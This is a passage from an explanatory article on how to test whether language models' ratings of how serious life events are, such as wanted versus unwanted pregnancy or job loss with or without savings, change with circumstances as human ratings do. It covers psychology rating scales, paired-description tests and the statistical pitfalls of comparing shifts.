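# Whether language models' ratings of how serious a life event is change with the circumstances

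## What a rating of a life event's seriousness measures

People asked to rate from 0 to 100 how serious it is to lose a job would probably give a higher number for a person with no savings than for a person with two years of living costs in the bank. A gravity rating is a number like this, given on a stated scale, for how serious an event is for the person it happens to. Having savings is a circumstance, meaning a fact about the person or the situation that can change how serious the same event is. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also produce gravity ratings on request. The question is whether their ratings change when the circumstance changes, and whether they change in the same way as people's ratings.

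There is a decent case that ratings of a life event's seriousness should change with the circumstances. Spence, Kagan and Bifulco (2019) argue in *Why are life events troubling?* that circumstances influence the severity of an event, "sometimes radically". A pregnancy can be very good news if the couple planned it, want it and get on well, but it can become a source of distress if those circumstances change. Having another wage earner in the household can make losing a job less serious. If this is right, a model that rates job loss at 60 both with and without a second wage earner is wrong about at least one of the two cases. It is harder to say what the right ratings would be, because researchers have meant different things by such numbers.

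Three pairs of cases make good tests: a wanted and an unwanted pregnancy, a job loss with and without savings, and a sudden death and a death after a long illness. A search in October 2026 found no published study that puts these three pairs to both language models and people, though some work covers similar subjects. *Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) tests whether simulated personalities change as human ones do. Models play people with a given personality, are presented with a life event such as unemployment, divorce or childbirth, and then retake a personality questionnaire, but they don't rate the event. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Anxiety, Depression, and Stress Detection* (2025) uses 43 events from the best-known scale of life stress, but only as prompts for generating synthetic text about stress.

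### One weight per event

That scale is the Social Readjustment Rating Scale, which the American psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe published in 1967. It is a list of 43 events, each with one fixed weight. Wallace, Cooper and colleagues, in *The social readjustment rating scale*, recount how the weights came about. Holmes and Rahe gave the list to a convenience sample of 394 people, set marriage at 500, and asked for a number for every other event relative to marriage. They averaged the answers and divided by ten. The death of a spouse came out at 100, being fired at 47, pregnancy at 40 and a minor violation of the law at 11. (So the average rater put the death of a spouse at about 1,000, twice the figure for marriage.)

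A person using the scale ticks the events they went through in a period such as the past year and adds up the weights. Someone who lost a spouse (100), moved house (20) and had trouble with the boss (23) scores 143. Rahe found that people who scored about 150 would probably have another healthy year, while those who fell ill over the same period had typically scored above 300.

Holmes and Rahe asked raters how much social readjustment each event requires, meaning how much it changes a person's usual routine and for how long, *irrespective of whether the event is desirable*. The weight of 40 for pregnancy is therefore a judgement about upheaval. A wanted baby and an unwanted one might cause much the same upheaval, and a sensible person could rate a wanted pregnancy 65 for readjustment and near zero for gravity. This makes the weights a poor standard for checking a model's ratings of gravity,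 even before circumstances are considered.

Wallace and colleagues published an update in 2023. Between February and May 2021, they recruited 630 adults online, aiming to match the population's mix of age, sex and ethnicity. They got usable answers from 540 people aged 18 to 84, most of them British. Participants now rated events from 0 to 100, with marriage set at 50. The team also modernised the wording of 12 items, including the three that matter most here.

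| Wording in 1967 | Weight in 1967 | Wording in the update | Mean rating in the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of spouse | 100 | Death of a spouse or life partner | 86.8 |
| Being fired from work | 47 | Losing your job (redundancy, dismissal, etc.) | 61.0 |
| Pregnancy | 40 | Pregnancy (either yourself or being the father) | 64.7 |

The rating for pregnancy has risen by about 25 points and overtaken the rating for job loss. The total for the whole scale rose by 28%, while the order of the events stayed broadly the same (Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings and has a maximum of 1, was 0.75). The death of a spouse is one of the few events whose rating fell, but this fall means little, because the maximum rating is 100 and the mean can reach 100 only if every rater gives the maximum.

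The other changes also have several possible causes, since the country, the decade, the wording and the number format all changed together. Wallace and colleagues found no significant difference between how much the ratings changed for reworded items and for the rest. This is some evidence against an effect of wording, but the check pooled all 12 items, so it can't show whether widening "fired" to include redundancy changed the rating for job loss.

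Individual ratings varied widely around each mean. The standard errors for these three items are about one point, which with 540 raters implies a standard deviation of roughly 24 points between individuals. On 38 of the 43 items, ratings ranged from 0 to 100. Some of this variation presumably reflects differences between raters, since women gave higher ratings than men for family, personal, work and financial events. Some may also arise because people pictured different pregnancies and different job losses. The data can't separate these two explanations, because an item like "pregnancy" gives no further detail.

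The main objection to giving each life event a fixed weight is that the same event can be more or less serious depending on the circumstances. Spence, Bunn and colleagues (2015) argue in *Measuring Life Events and Their Association With Clinical Disorder* that the likely severity of almost all events, apart from the very worst, depends on context. They do not regard pregnancy as inherently stressful, but would score it much higher if it was unplanned, if the relationship was unstable, or if there was trouble with health, money or housing. The 1967 weights give a divorce 73 whether it follows ten years of separation or ends an abusive marriage. This variation within a single category of event is called intracategory variability, and Dohrenwend (2006) traces most of the weaknesses of event checklists to it in *Inventorying Stressful Life Events as Risk Factors for Psychopathology*.

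In support of the scale, Wallace and colleagues cite an earlier study of Florida residents in which the original version predicted symptoms of stress, and did so better with all of its items than with only the undesirable or uncontrollable ones. Crude weights may be good enough when adding up many events over many people, because some of the errors will cancel. But a gravity rating covers one event in one person's life, so errors cannot cancel in this way.

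Bifulco, Spence and colleagues (2019), in *Web-Based Measure of Life Events Using Computerized Life Events and Assessment Record*, compared a plain checklist with a web questionnaire on which people describe the circumstances of each event and rate its severity themselves. Among their 328 participants, those with at least one severe event on the web questionnaire had 3.5 times the odds of being depressed. The corresponding figure for the checklist was 1.06, which is practically no association. The difference seems to favour asking about circumstances, but some of the association on the web questionnaire could be due to depression affecting the ratings, because participants reported their events and symptoms in the same study and a depressed person may well rate the same event as more severe.

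### Keeping the circumstances and removing the reaction

The British researchers George Brown and Tirril Harris designed an interview in the 1970s with this difficulty in mind. Their Life Events and Difficulties Schedule keeps the circumstances of an event and leaves out the person's reaction to it. *Stressful Life Events and Reward Processing in Adults* (Min, Mazurka and colleagues, 2024) explains clearly how it works in practice.

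The rating process begins with a long interview about health, housing, money, work, relationships and so on. The interviewer asks what happened, when, and in what circumstances. In this study, the interviewers were specifically trained not to ask how the participant felt about an event. Research assistants then wrote up each recorded interview as a set of short accounts and deleted any mention of the person's reaction. A panel of two to four other assistants, who did not know whether the participant was depressed, read the accounts and rated each event on a five-point scale from "marked" to "little/none". They used a manual with detailed rules and more than 5,000 past examples to anchor their ratings, and settled disagreements by discussion.

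The panel rates contextual threat. Brown and Harris define this as the feeling one would expect the event to cause in most people who shared the person's biography and situation, regardless of the person's reported reaction or any later symptoms. *The influence of life events on first and recurrent admissions* reproduces this definition. *Threatening Life Events and Difficulties and Psychotic Disorder* (Beards, Fisher and colleagues, 2020) describes contextual threat in terms of an average person with a similar life, and uses a shorter, four-point scale (marked, moderate, some, little or none).

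The line between a circumstance and a reaction is not always sharp, as the pregnancy pair shows. The written account includes the fact that a woman had been trying for a child for two years, which is a circumstance, but leaves out that she wept when she saw the test result, which is a reaction. "Wanted" could describe either. In paired descriptions (two descriptions of one event that differ in a single circumstance), it is better to express wanting as a plan the woman already had, because otherwise the description more or less contains the rating.

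Agreement between trained raters is usually measured with kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. Min and colleagues report kappas between 0.74 and 0.78 for threat. Their raters agreed perfectly on whether the person's own behaviour had contributed to the event. *Acquisition of Rater Agreement for the Stressful Life Events Schedule* reports somewhat lower kappas for threat in a related interview, with 0.64 for events at work and 0.60 for deaths. Since people with a manual and months of practice disagree about some deaths, a model that occasionally differs from one of them has not necessarily made an error.

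According to Spence and colleagues (2015), the interview takes one to two hours, and the whole procedure, with full ratings and checking, takes up to 16 hours per person. This largely explains why checklists have survived. *Measuring life events* (1990) accepts that contextual threat deals with the variability within categories but finds that it "has problems of its own", and recommends a different method based on interviews with 429 adults. One weakness is that a handful of research assistants must estimate what most people would feel, and they can agree closely even if their shared idea of most people is inaccurate.

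### Three human standards

One could compare a model's ratings with at least three sets of human ratings. Lay observers rate an event from a description, without training. Trained raters also work from a description, but follow the rules of contextual threat. Experiencers rate an event they lived through.

The raters behind the Social Readjustment Rating Scale are mostly lay observers, although they were instructed to draw on their own experience too. Wallace and colleagues asked how far each rating rested on personal experience, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (completely). The average was 56 for pregnancy and 47 for job loss, but only 18 for the death of a spouse, where at least half of the raters answered zero. So the heaviest weight on the scale comes largely from people imagining widowhood. Raters' reliance on experience had almost no correlation with the ratings they gave, but this is weak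 evidence that experience makes little difference, at least for bereavement, because only 16 of the 540 participants gave their current status as widowed or as having lost a life partner.

Bifulco and colleagues compared people's ratings of their own life events with those of trained raters. Thirty participants completed both the web questionnaire and the full interview, and 48 events were covered by both. The participants and the trained raters agreed on whether an event was severe with a kappa of only 0.25, and with so few events the confidence interval includes zero. Their ratings on the five-point scale had intraclass correlations (another measure of agreement with a maximum of 1) of about 0.5. Close agreement with the trained raters was unlikely, because people's own ratings were not very consistent over time. When a separate group filled in the web questionnaire again three to four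 weeks later, the correlation between their two ratings was just 0.42 for an event's short-term threat and 0.63 for its long-term threat.

A similar gap exists in the assessment of symptoms, which is a different task from rating events. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (2026), two experts read 187 interview transcripts and estimated how severe each person's post-traumatic stress was. Their estimates agreed almost perfectly with each other (an intraclass correlation of 0.96) but only moderately with the scores people had given themselves (a correlation of 0.44). GPT-5, a model from OpenAI, came significantly closer to the self-reports than the experts did, which makes it the better judge only if the self-reports are taken as the truth.

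Disagreement among the three groups is unsurprising. The experiencer knows things that no written account contains, but their mood that day affects the rating, and they may have had months to get used to what happened. The trained rater has to ignore the experiencer's reaction even when it is informative. The lay observer fills gaps in the description with guesses. The groups also answer different questions. Only the experiencer can report how bad the event was for them. The trained rater's measure, contextual threat, is an estimate of how badly the event would affect most people in that position. A lay observer's rating is evidence of how ordinary people interpret a description.

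Lay observers seem the fairest comparison for paired descriptions, since they can read exactly the same words as the model. But matching their ratings is a limited achievement, because a model could do so exactly and still share every mistake they make about what bereavement is like. When a chatbot is talking with someone who has just lost a husband, the rating that matters is the bereaved person's own.

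### How a language model arrives at a number

A language model calculates how likely each piece of text in its vocabulary is to come next in a given text. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. When the prompt describes a job loss and ends with a request for a rating from 1 to 10, the next piece is likely to be a numeral. Suppose the model gives "6" a probability of 0.2, "7" a probability of 0.5 and "8" a probability of 0.3. If the software draws at random according to these probabilities, as it commonly does, about half of all runs will produce a 7, and the average rating will be about 7.1. Stallman (2025), who used one of OpenAI's models to score what people wrote about hypothetical misfortunes, also notes that such models respond probabilistically. Many current models also write out their reasoning before the number. The software draws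 that text piece by piece as well, so two runs can produce different reasoning and end with different ratings.

With the randomness switched off, a model always gives the most probable numeral, so repeated answers mostly agree. That agreement is slightly misleading. Suppose taking away the savings changes the probabilities of 6, 7 and 8 to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The average rises from 7.1 to 7.4, but the most probable answer jumps from 7 to 8. With slightly different probabilities, the average could have risen just as much without changing the most probable answer. A single answer is therefore a rough measure of a circumstance's effect, and the mean of many randomly sampled answers is a better one.

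Averaging over runs does not remove differences between models, which can be large. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, built 880 automatic raters by combining 11 open models with various ways of prompting and scoring, and had them rate the symptoms of depression in 189 interviews. The choice of model accounted for 30% of the variance in the scores, while stable differences between the people interviewed accounted for 10.5%. Even among reasonably accurate raters, two picked at random gave conflicting screening results for 40% of the participants on average.

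These are ratings of symptoms, and ratings of seriousness may be more reliable. Still, the result is a reason not to draw conclusions from a single 7 given by one model under one prompt. Part of the problem is that some raters give consistently higher ratings than others. Subtracting a model's rating of one description from its rating of another under the same prompt removes a constant tendency of that kind, but it would not remove all disagreement. In Lin's data, raters that flagged equal numbers of people still made different choices for about one participant in five.

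## How a change in ratings is measured and compared

The basic measure of a circumstance's effect is the shift between two paired descriptions, which is the mean rating of the second minus the mean rating of the first. The order of the pair is fixed in advance. A shift is evidence about a circumstance only if the two descriptions differ in nothing but that circumstance, which is hard to ensure. It can be compared with people's shift only if people rated the same descriptions under the same conditions, which is also hard to arrange.

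### Writing the descriptions

For a job loss, the first description might read: "Last week Maria, who is 41, lost her job at a packaging firm. Her savings would cover two years of rent and bills." In the second description, "two years" becomes "two days". The description that should be more serious goes second, so a positive shift means that the rating rose as expected. The researcher has to choose the order before looking at any ratings, because someone who chooses it afterwards can make every shift positive.

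The savings might cause a change in the rating, but so might any edit, a longer text or one particular phrase. Two further versions of the description help to rule out these other causes.

| Version | What it contains | What the rating should do |
|---|---|---|
| First description | Packaging firm, savings for two years | Serve as the starting point |
| Second description | Packaging firm, savings for two days | Rise |
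| Irrelevant detail | Stationery firm, savings for two years | Stay about the same |
| Paraphrase | The facts of the first description in other words | Stay about the same |

When the circumstance needs a whole sentence, such as "she and her partner had decided against having children", the control version gets an irrelevant sentence with the same number of words. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) shows why equal length matters. It compares patient descriptions that ten models wrote with and without a psychological formulation of the case to follow. The two kinds of text seemed to differ in threat, but this difference collapsed when texts of equal length were compared. The differences in the patients' strategies and appraisals kept over 90% of their size.

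This way of testing comes from software engineering. Programmers often don't know the right output for a given input, but they do know how two outputs should relate. For example, if there are no one-way streets, the shortest route from A to B should be as long as the shortest route back. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to language software under the name CheckList. In an invariance test, the researchers made a change that should not matter and expected the same output. In a directional expectation test, they made a change that should push the output one way. For instance, they added "You are lame." to tweets addressed to an airline, and a program failed if its sentiment score became more positive by over 0.1. Google's commercial program of 2019 failed 34.6% of the tests with added negative phrases. Its sentiment classification also changed in 20.8% of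 cases when only a place name changed.

Those programs are long out of date, but the method is still used. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) applies it to language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a model's mental-health evaluations of the same content in English and Chinese, which is an invariance test across languages.

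For Maria, changing the savings is a directional test, while the stationery firm and the paraphrase are invariance tests. The directional test is very lenient on its own, because a model that raises its rating by 2 points passes even if people raise theirs by 45. The model's shift therefore also needs to be compared with the human shift.

The invariance tests need a tolerance, like the 0.1 in CheckList, because two means are almost never identical. A researcher might decide that a change of up to 3 points on a scale of 0 to 100 is too small to matter. The model then counts as invariant if the whole confidence interval for its shift lies between −3 and 3. An interval that includes zero is not enough, because a small, noisy test can easily produce one. Recalculating the shift with a paraphrase of the second description also helps, because if losing the savings adds 25 points in one wording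 and 8 in another, neither figure is very reliable.

### Separate people and separate sessions

Each person should see only one version, chosen at random. Each of the model's ratings should come from a new session, because earlier text in a session can affect the answer. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) used a similar method to study how models judge short descriptions of legal cases. The researchers put each description in a separate chat and changed only the detail under study. They averaged 10 valid answers per model, making up to 30 attempts, and left out refusals and answers without a number. Leaving out refusals could distort the measured shift if a model refuses more often for the graver description, so a researcher should count the refusals for each version.

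The number of runs needed depends on how much the answers vary. If a model's ratings of the same description have a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, the 95% interval for the shift is about ±4.4 points with 10 runs per description and ±1.4 points with 100.

Running a model more times does not reduce its bias. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) advises researchers not to use a model in place of human participants if its estimated bias is as large as the effect they want to detect, since even infinitely many runs would not detect the effect reliably. A test of seriousness ratings measures the bias itself, and extra runs only make that estimate more precise.

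Showing both descriptions to everyone and collecting two ratings from each person would require fewer participants, but it can enlarge the shift. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) explains that some facts are hard to evaluate alone and much easier to evaluate next to an alternative. In one experiment it reviews, people said what salary they would pay a programmer. One candidate had written 70 programs in the relevant language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, while the other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Hardly anyone can tell whether 70 programs is a lot without a comparison. People who saw both candidates offered more to the experienced one ($33,200 against $31,200), while people who saw only one candidate offered less to the experienced one ($26,800) than to the one with better grades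 ($32,700).

Savings of £6,000 are probably hard to evaluate on their own, but they are plainly small next to £60,000. People who read two descriptions that differ only in the savings may also guess what the study is about. Having the same person rate the second description a week later only partly solves these problems because, as Hsee and colleagues point out, people may remember the first description and compare the two.

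Separate ratings have a weakness too, because each description can bring its own standard of comparison to mind. In an experiment by Michael Birnbaum, people rated the size of the number 9 higher than other people rated 221. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, traced this result to the response scale of 1 to 10, on which about half of the raters gave 9 a rating of 9. On a slider without numbers, people rated 221 higher than other people rated 9. But on the same slider, people rated −2 higher than other people rated 2, presumably because −2 brings other negative numbers to mind.

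Raters may still judge an event against similar events, even though the famous example of this problem doesn't hold up. Someone reading about a death after a long illness, for instance, may well rate it relative to other deaths after long illnesses. Giving every rater the same few reference events, each with an assigned number, should reduce this problem.

Models also give different ratings when they can compare amounts. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, had models rate how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to 50 (very happy). Two of the models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, did this in three formats, with 30 simulated participants per format. They rated the amounts in separate prompts, one after another with their earlier ratings in view, or all in a single list.

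Marks and Vollberg fitted curves in which the strength of the rating grows as a power of the amount of money. The exponent was about 0.16 to 0.20 in separate prompts, 0.34 to 0.56 with earlier ratings in view, and 0.87 to 0.98 in the list. Doubling a win raises the rating by about 15% when the exponent is 0.2 and by about 87% when it is 0.9.

The list also changed the format of the answer, and writing 40 numbers in a row might encourage a model to spread them out. But showing the earlier ratings didn't change the answer format and still produced part of the effect. The experiment covers only small sums of money and how the model says it would feel itself, so we can't use it to estimate how much a side-by-side presentation would add to a shift for job loss.

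If people rate descriptions separately and a model rates them together, the model could seem to overreact purely because of the format, which is a good reason not to mix formats. Separate presentation is the better default for both, since someone who tells a chatbot about losing their job doesn't usually also describe the same situation with more money. Joint presentation instead tests whether the model treats the circumstance as relevant once the contrast is obvious.

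### From ratings to a comparison

With mean ratings for both descriptions from people and from the model, the rest is arithmetic:

- Human shift = people's mean for the second description − people's mean for the first
- Model shift = the model's mean for the second description − the model's mean for the first
- Difference = model shift − human shift
- Shift ratio = model shift ÷ human shift

(Research on moral dilemmas has a relative of the model shift, the contextual preference shift.) All the numbers in the following example are invented.

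| Event (invented data) | People | Model | Human shift | Model shift | Difference | Shift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy, wanted then unwanted | 25 to 70 | 40 to 62 | 45 | 22 | −23 | 0.49 |
| Job loss, with then without savings | 55 to 80 | 50 to 90 | 25 | 40 | +15 | 1.6 |
| Death, after long illness then sudden | 88 to 92 | 90 to 90 | 4 (± 5) | 0 | −4 | Not usable |

For pregnancy, the model's rating shifts in the same direction as people's but only about half as far, which is under-reaction. For job loss, it shifts 1.6 times as far, which is overcorrection. A negative ratio would mean a reversal, with the model's rating shifting in the opposite direction. The ratios also need intervals. With 75 people per description and a standard deviation of 25 points between people, the human shift for pregnancy has a margin of about 8 points. If the model's shift has a margin of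 2, the ratio is between about 0.4 and 0.6, so the under-reaction is clear.

The case of death is different because the human shift could be anything from −1 to 9. The model's shift of 0 would be exactly right if the true human shift were 0, but dividing it by the estimated human shift of 4 gives a ratio of 0, which looks like a total failure to react. If the model had moved by 3 points, the ratio would be 0.33 for a human shift of 9, 3 for a human shift of 1 and −3 for a human shift of −1. Subtracting the human shift from the model's still gives a usable result. The difference is −4, with a range from −9 to 1 if the model's own uncertainty is negligible, so the model's shift is at most 9 points below the human shift and may not be below it at all.

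A larger sample could settle the question. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, a researcher would need about 190 people per description for a margin of error of 5 points, and about 610 per description for an 80% chance of distinguishing a true shift of 4 points from zero.

A model can be close to people's ratings on average and still get the shift badly wrong. In the pregnancy example, the model's average over the two descriptions is 51 and people's is 47.5, a difference of only 3.5 points. But the model is 15 points too high for the wanted pregnancy and 8 too low for the unwanted one. These errors largely cancel in the average but add up to a 23-point error in the shift. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes the general case, in which a model's ratings are too high by some amount in one condition and too low by the same amount in the other. The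 model's average error is then zero, but its estimate of the shift is wrong by twice that amount.

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) had models predict people's climate beliefs, support for climate policies and environmental behaviour, with and without an intervention. Models that were about equally good at predicting people's answers differed in how well they predicted the intervention's effect. Choosing the prompt that best matched individual answers worsened predictions of the effect more often than it improved them. So a study that shows only that a model's ratings of how serious events are resemble people's ratings doesn't establish whether the model's ratings change with the circumstances.

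### What a scale from 0 to 100 can support

The shift ratio only makes sense if a step of 10 points means roughly the same everywhere on the scale. Birnbaum and Sotoodeh (1991), in *Measurement of Stress*, give some reason to assume this about people. They had 95 students compare 15 events from Holmes and Rahe's list in pairs. In one task the students judged the ratio between the stress of two events, and in another the difference.

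True ratios and differences would often rank the pairs differently. On the 1967 weights, the death of a spouse (100) and a jail term (63) differ by 37, while a child leaving home (29) and a vacation (13) differ by only 16. But the second pair has the larger ratio, 2.2 compared with 1.6. The students' "ratios" and "differences" put the pairs in nearly the same order, and Birnbaum and Sotoodeh conclude that the students were subtracting in both tasks, whatever their instructions.

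If that is right, judgements of stress form an interval scale, like temperature in degrees Celsius. A rise of 20 degrees is twice a rise of 10, but a day at 20 degrees is not twice as hot as a day at 10, because the zero is arbitrary. So in the invented example, it would be a mistake to call the unwanted pregnancy 2.8 times as serious as the wanted one (70 divided by 25). The shift ratio avoids this problem because it divides one difference by another.

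Birnbaum and Sotoodeh also found that ratings of single events from 0 to 100 rose in a straight line with the scale they had derived from the comparisons. This supports treating the step from 30 to 40 as equal to the step from 70 to 80, at least for the average ratings of a group of students. For models, this is an assumption, and a slightly doubtful one, because the two models in Marks and Vollberg's study used the same scale so differently from one format to the next.

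The students also rated combinations of two and three events, which matters here because a circumstance is often a second misfortune, such as an illness at the time of a job loss. The worst event in a combination had the most influence and each further event added less, so the ratings were not simple sums. With the fitted values, Birnbaum and Sotoodeh's equation adds about 13 points to the rating of marriage for an injury or illness, but only about 7 to the rating of a spouse's death. The same circumstance should therefore change people's ratings less for graver events, and a model that adds the same number of points every time would not be rating as people do.

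These values differ from the 1967 weights in the order of the events. Holmes and Rahe's raters put a jail term (63) well above the death of a close friend (37), while the students put the friend's death higher. The two studies used different people and different methods, so the reason is unclear. A better scale of judgement also doesn't necessarily predict illness better. *Psychophysical Scaling of Stressful Life Events*, a reply, reported that neither set of values predicted the physical symptoms of 115 students significantly better than counting the events.

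### Ceilings and spread

The shift for a grave event can also be small because ratings can't go above the top of the scale. Suppose that 40 of every 100 people would give a death after a long illness the maximum of 100. They can't rate a sudden death higher, even if they think it is much worse. If the other 60 each add 10 points, the mean rises by 6 points, although it might have risen by 10 on a longer scale. A model's ratings can be limited in the same way. In Marks and Vollberg's experiment, Gemini 3 Flash rated wins of £0.20 to £2 at 76% of the maximum on average and wins of £6 to £12 at almost 100%, which leaves almost no room to rate a win of £1 million higher.

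A researcher should therefore report how many ratings are at the maximum, and preferably choose pairs whose first description scores near the middle of the scale. Ratings at the minimum matter too, since many people may rate a wanted pregnancy at 0. Marks and Vollberg suggest trying scales without an upper limit. Holmes and Rahe originally used such a scale, with marriage set at 500 and raters free to go as far above that as they liked. But Birnbaum and Sotoodeh warn that such estimates aren't linearly related to scales from other methods, so without an upper limit, equal differences in ratings may no longer represent equal differences in seriousness.

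Researchers often divide a shift in ratings by the standard deviation of the ratings to get a standardised effect, which can mislead when people's ratings and a model's ratings differ in spread. For example, if both shift by 10 points, but people's ratings have a standard deviation of 25 and the model's have a standard deviation of 5, the standardised effects are 0.4 and 2. The model appears to react five times as strongly as people, although the shifts are equal. If researchers switch off the model's randomness, its ratings could have a standard deviation of zero, and the standardised effect would be undefined.

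The human standard deviation mostly reflects disagreement between people, while the model's reflects variation between runs of one program. It is therefore better to compare the shifts in points, or to divide both shifts by the human standard deviation, which gives 0.4 in both cases.

Correlations are also standardised quantities, and noise affects them similarly. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) finds that correlations between personality traits are stronger in models' answers than in people's, by a factor of 1.55. When the researchers added random noise to the models' answers, the factor fell to as little as 1.12. Much of the models' apparent exaggeration may therefore have arisen because their answers lacked the noise present in people's.

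### Many pairs at once

With, say, 60 pairs instead of three, a researcher can plot the model shift against the human shift for each pair and fit a straight line:

Model shift = intercept + slope × human shift

A model that moved exactly as people do would have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. The slope is the number of points by which the model shift grows for each extra point of human shift. The intercept is the model shift to expect where people don't shift at all. If the graver-sounding description always goes second, a positive intercept means that the model adds points for bad-sounding details that leave people unmoved. (If the order within pairs is arbitrary, the intercept means very little.)

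The slope and the shift ratio are the same only if the intercept is zero. If the intercept is 8 and the slope is 0.6, the model shifts by 14 points where people shift by 10, a ratio of 1.4, and by 32 points where people shift by 40, a ratio of 0.8. The model reacts more strongly than people do to minor circumstances and less strongly to major ones, but this would not show in a single average ratio.

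Noise in the human shifts makes the slope too low. Each human shift is an estimate from a limited number of people, and another sample would give a somewhat different number. Some pairs look as if they have a large human shift partly because of chance, and the model shift for those pairs is not correspondingly large, so the line comes out flatter. On average,

Measured slope = true slope × V ÷ (V + E)

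where V is the variance of the true human shifts across the pairs and E is the variance of their sampling error. Suppose that the true shifts have a standard deviation of 10 points, so V is 100. With 50 people per description and a standard deviation of 25 between people, each human shift has a standard error of 5 points, so E is 25. The measured slope is then 100 ÷ 125, or 0.8 times the true one. A model that matches people perfectly would appear to under-react by a fifth. If the average shift is 20 points, it would also get an intercept of 4, and so appear to react to details that don't matter. With 200 people per description, the slope would be 0.94.

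Noise in the model shifts makes this slope less certain but doesn't lower it, because the regression predicts the model's shifts from people's. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) covers the reverse case, in which researchers predict people's responses from a model's. In that case, noise in the model's answers flattens the line, and averaging more runs per prompt removes the bias in the limit. More model runs can't correct a line that is too flat because too few people took part.

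Researchers who cannot recruit more people can try to correct the slope. In one method, simulation extrapolation, they add extra noise, observe how fast the slope falls, and extrapolate back to no noise. In the example, doubling the error variance to 50 would lower the slope from 0.8 to 0.67. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026), a study of interview quality that used models as judges, checks its regressions this way. The main results held up, although some characteristics were no longer statistically significant.

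*When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (2025) concerns a related problem in medicine, estimating whether a treatment works better for people with higher initial values. It shows that an established correction can give a slope further from the truth than the uncorrected one. Reporting both the corrected and uncorrected slopes is probably sensible.

Many studies instead report a correlation, which doesn't measure whether the model's shifts are the same size as the human ones. If a model halves every human shift, so that 10 becomes 5, 20 becomes 10 and 40 becomes 20, the correlation is still 1 because the points lie on a straight line. It would also be 1 if the model doubled every shift. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar and colleagues found that the predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones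 but were systematically too large.

Averages can hide errors even more thoroughly. In the invented example, the model's shift is 23 points smaller than people's for pregnancy and 15 points larger for job loss, an average error of 19 points ignoring sign. But the errors partly cancel when the shifts are averaged across the two events, giving 31 points for the model and 35 for people. The average of the model's two shift ratios is 1.04, which looks almost perfect.

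## Wanted and unwanted pregnancy

A positive pregnancy test is good news for a couple who have been trying for a baby, but may be unwelcome to a couple who have decided against having one. Savings make a job loss easier to bear but rarely turn it into good news, so pregnancy is the clearest test of the three. If people rate the two pregnancies 25 and 70, as in the invented example, a model that gives every pregnancy a rating of 47.5 would be wrong by 22.5 points for both, and any other fixed rating would be further off for one of them. Even 20 people per description would be enough to distinguish a difference this large from zero.

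"Serious" can mean bad or momentous, so some raters will give a wanted pregnancy a high number because it is momentous. "How serious a problem is this for her?" is less ambiguous. A scale that starts at 0 also cannot record that an event is good. If people think a wanted pregnancy is wonderful and a model treats it as neutral, both will answer 0 and appear to agree. A second question, with answers from very bad to very good, would show the difference.

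### What existing rating studies offer

Holmes and Rahe's Social Readjustment Rating Scale has a single item for pregnancy, so it can't show how people's ratings differ between wanted and unwanted pregnancies. The psychiatrist Eugene Paykel and his colleagues scaled a different list of events in the United States in 1971, and a London study followed in 1976. The American raters included a mixed group of psychiatric patients. Their weights for the 14 events that also appear on Holmes and Rahe's scale correlated closely with the weights on that scale. They generally rated "exits", in which someone leaves a person's life, higher than "entrances", in which someone joins it.

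A baby is an entrance whether or not the parents wanted one, so that pattern can't show whether ratings differ between wanted and unwanted pregnancies. That comparison needs mean ratings of both from the same raters. A search in October 2026 found no such figures from either study, though their original tables are still the first place to look.

In *Psychosocial stress in pregnancy and its relation to the onset of premature labour* (1979), Newton, Webster and colleagues asked 100 women at a maternity hospital in Hull and 60 at one in Manchester to rate how much "worry, disruption, or upheaval" each of 59 events would cause. The scale ran from 1 to 100, with getting married set at 50 as a reference point. Unwanted pregnancy averaged 58 in Hull and 63 in Manchester, higher than moving house (38 and 43) but lower than a husband losing his job (72 and 79). The list has no item for a wanted pregnancy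 to compare with these ratings, presumably because it was meant for women who were already pregnant.

Wallace and colleagues' mean for plain "pregnancy", 64.7 with marriage also at 50, is a poor substitute for the missing number. The ratings are four decades apart, come from different kinds of people and answer different questions, since Wallace and colleagues asked about readjustment rather than worry. Subtracting 64.7 from the ratings in Hull and Manchester gives −6.7 and −1.7, which would make an unwanted pregnancy slightly *less* serious than pregnancy in general, but this result is almost certainly an artefact of those differences.

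Wording matters even within one study. Raters in the update gave "gaining a new family member", with birth as the first example, a mean of 51.8, which is 13 points below pregnancy, even though pregnancy commonly leads to birth. The word "gaining" may have made them think of a welcome baby, or they may have rated the months before the birth separately from the arrival. The two items differ in too many ways to serve as a matched pair.

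### Unplanned, mistimed and unwanted

Newton and colleagues' item is worded "unwanted", while many other studies use "unplanned" or "unintended", and these words don't mean the same thing. The research organisation Child Trends (2014) gives the usual definition, in which a pregnancy is unintended if, at conception, it was either mistimed (the mother wanted it later) or unwanted (she did not want it then or at any time in the future).

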